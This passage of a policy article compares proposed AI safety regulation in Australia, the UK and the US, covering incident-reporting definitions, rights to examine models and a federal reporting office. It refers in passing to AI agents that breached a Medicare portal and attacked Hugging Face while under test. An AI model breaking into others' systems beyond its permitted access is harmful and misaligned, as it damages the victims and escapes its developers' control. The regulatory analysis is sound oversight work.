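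### Australia's proposed regulator

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review and proposed a new AI safety regulator. Developers of the most advanced models would have to keep their systems secure, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly and follow updated standards. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the regulator could impose "significant penalties". The country's AI Safety Institute would give it technical help.

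The review's recommendations on reporting suit the 2026 incidents better than California's law does. They call for deadlines and would cover misaligned behaviour (a model acting in ways its developer did not intend) as well as cyber incidents caused by agents. They also suggest protections for companies that report near misses. A parliamentary committee had already recommended limiting how voluntary disclosures can be used against the companies that make them, but the government's announcement did not mention this.

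The government has not defined an incident, a frontier company or "rapidly", and it has not said whether directors could be personally liable. If any unexpected action by an agent counts as an incident, the regulator could receive thousands of reports about harmless mistakes. If the definition requires injury, it will not cover another incident like the Medicare one. A reasonable middle course would be to require developers to report promptly whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to somebody else's system, and to report each quarter how many attempts their own controls stopped.

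The other difficulty is that the rules would apply only to companies that want to operate in Australia. That gives the government some leverage over OpenAI, but the agent that entered the Medicare portal was part of an internal test and was not serving an Australian customer. A foreign developer with no Australian business could cause the same breach without coming under the new law, and the records needed to investigate it would be abroad.

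Companies could also fairly ask the government to improve its own detection. The Department of Home Affairs has ordered a stocktake of government systems by March 2027 to find weaknesses that AI agents could exploit, iTnews reported. Victims with good monitoring provide a second source of information, as when Hugging Face found the attack before the developer did. Australia's new regulator may not exist for some time, because the government still has to draft the law and consult on it.

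### Britain and the right to examine models

The UK's AI Security Institute is one of the world's best-known public testing bodies for AI, but developers cooperate with it voluntarily. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* noted that the institute has no statutory power. On 18 November, another parliamentary committee listed ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including no legal right to examine models and no duty to report incidents. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before its release or disclosure when something goes wrong.

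The committee wants a separate regulator that could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, and delay or ban a release, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The safeguards would apply during development, and developers would have to report near misses. A separate regulator would let the institute's scientists keep working informally with developers while another body handles penalties, but it would also mean finding experts for two organisations.

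Access to a model would not have been enough to prevent the Hugging Face attack. The institute had already evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and found it increasingly able to carry out long, complicated cyber operations, as OpenAI acknowledged. This was a useful warning about the model's abilities, but officials would have needed access to OpenAI's monitoring records to learn that its test environment was leaking. The right to examine unreleased models would matter more for the internal prototype, which played the larger part in the attack.

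The committee concedes that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling in the UK, but a developer that found the terms too intrusive might release its best models elsewhere first. A threat to do so would be more credible from a company with little British revenue.

High compliance costs could also protect the richest companies from competition. TechRadar's *'Nowhere in the world, including the UK'* raises this concern about OpenAI's support for mandatory rules, noting that a company with billions of dollars can more easily afford expensive independent tests. Exempting small developers from the heaviest duties, as California and New York do, would largely address this concern.

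### What Congress could require

In September Bonta and a bipartisan group of other attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI developers, citing the recent incidents and warnings from insiders. The FRONTIER Act would improve on separate state investigations by having one federal office receive incident reports from every developer. When one developer reported a problem, the office could ask the others whether they had it too.

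The bill's definition of an incident is especially important because the July version would also limit what states can add. If Congress copied California's requirement of death or injury into such a law, developers could leave another Medicare breach unreported, and states might be unable to close the gap. Representative Lori Trahan's plan for a federal minimum would let states close it, but would leave developers with several sets of rules to follow.

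Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to go further and make companies publish the instructions engineers gave their agents and a record of what the agents did. Outsiders could then check a developer's account. But publishing the full record could also teach attackers how to repeat the break-in and expose weaknesses the victim hasn't yet fixed. Congress could instead require developers to give the full record to the regulator and the victim at once, and to publish an edited version after the victim has fixed the weaknesses.
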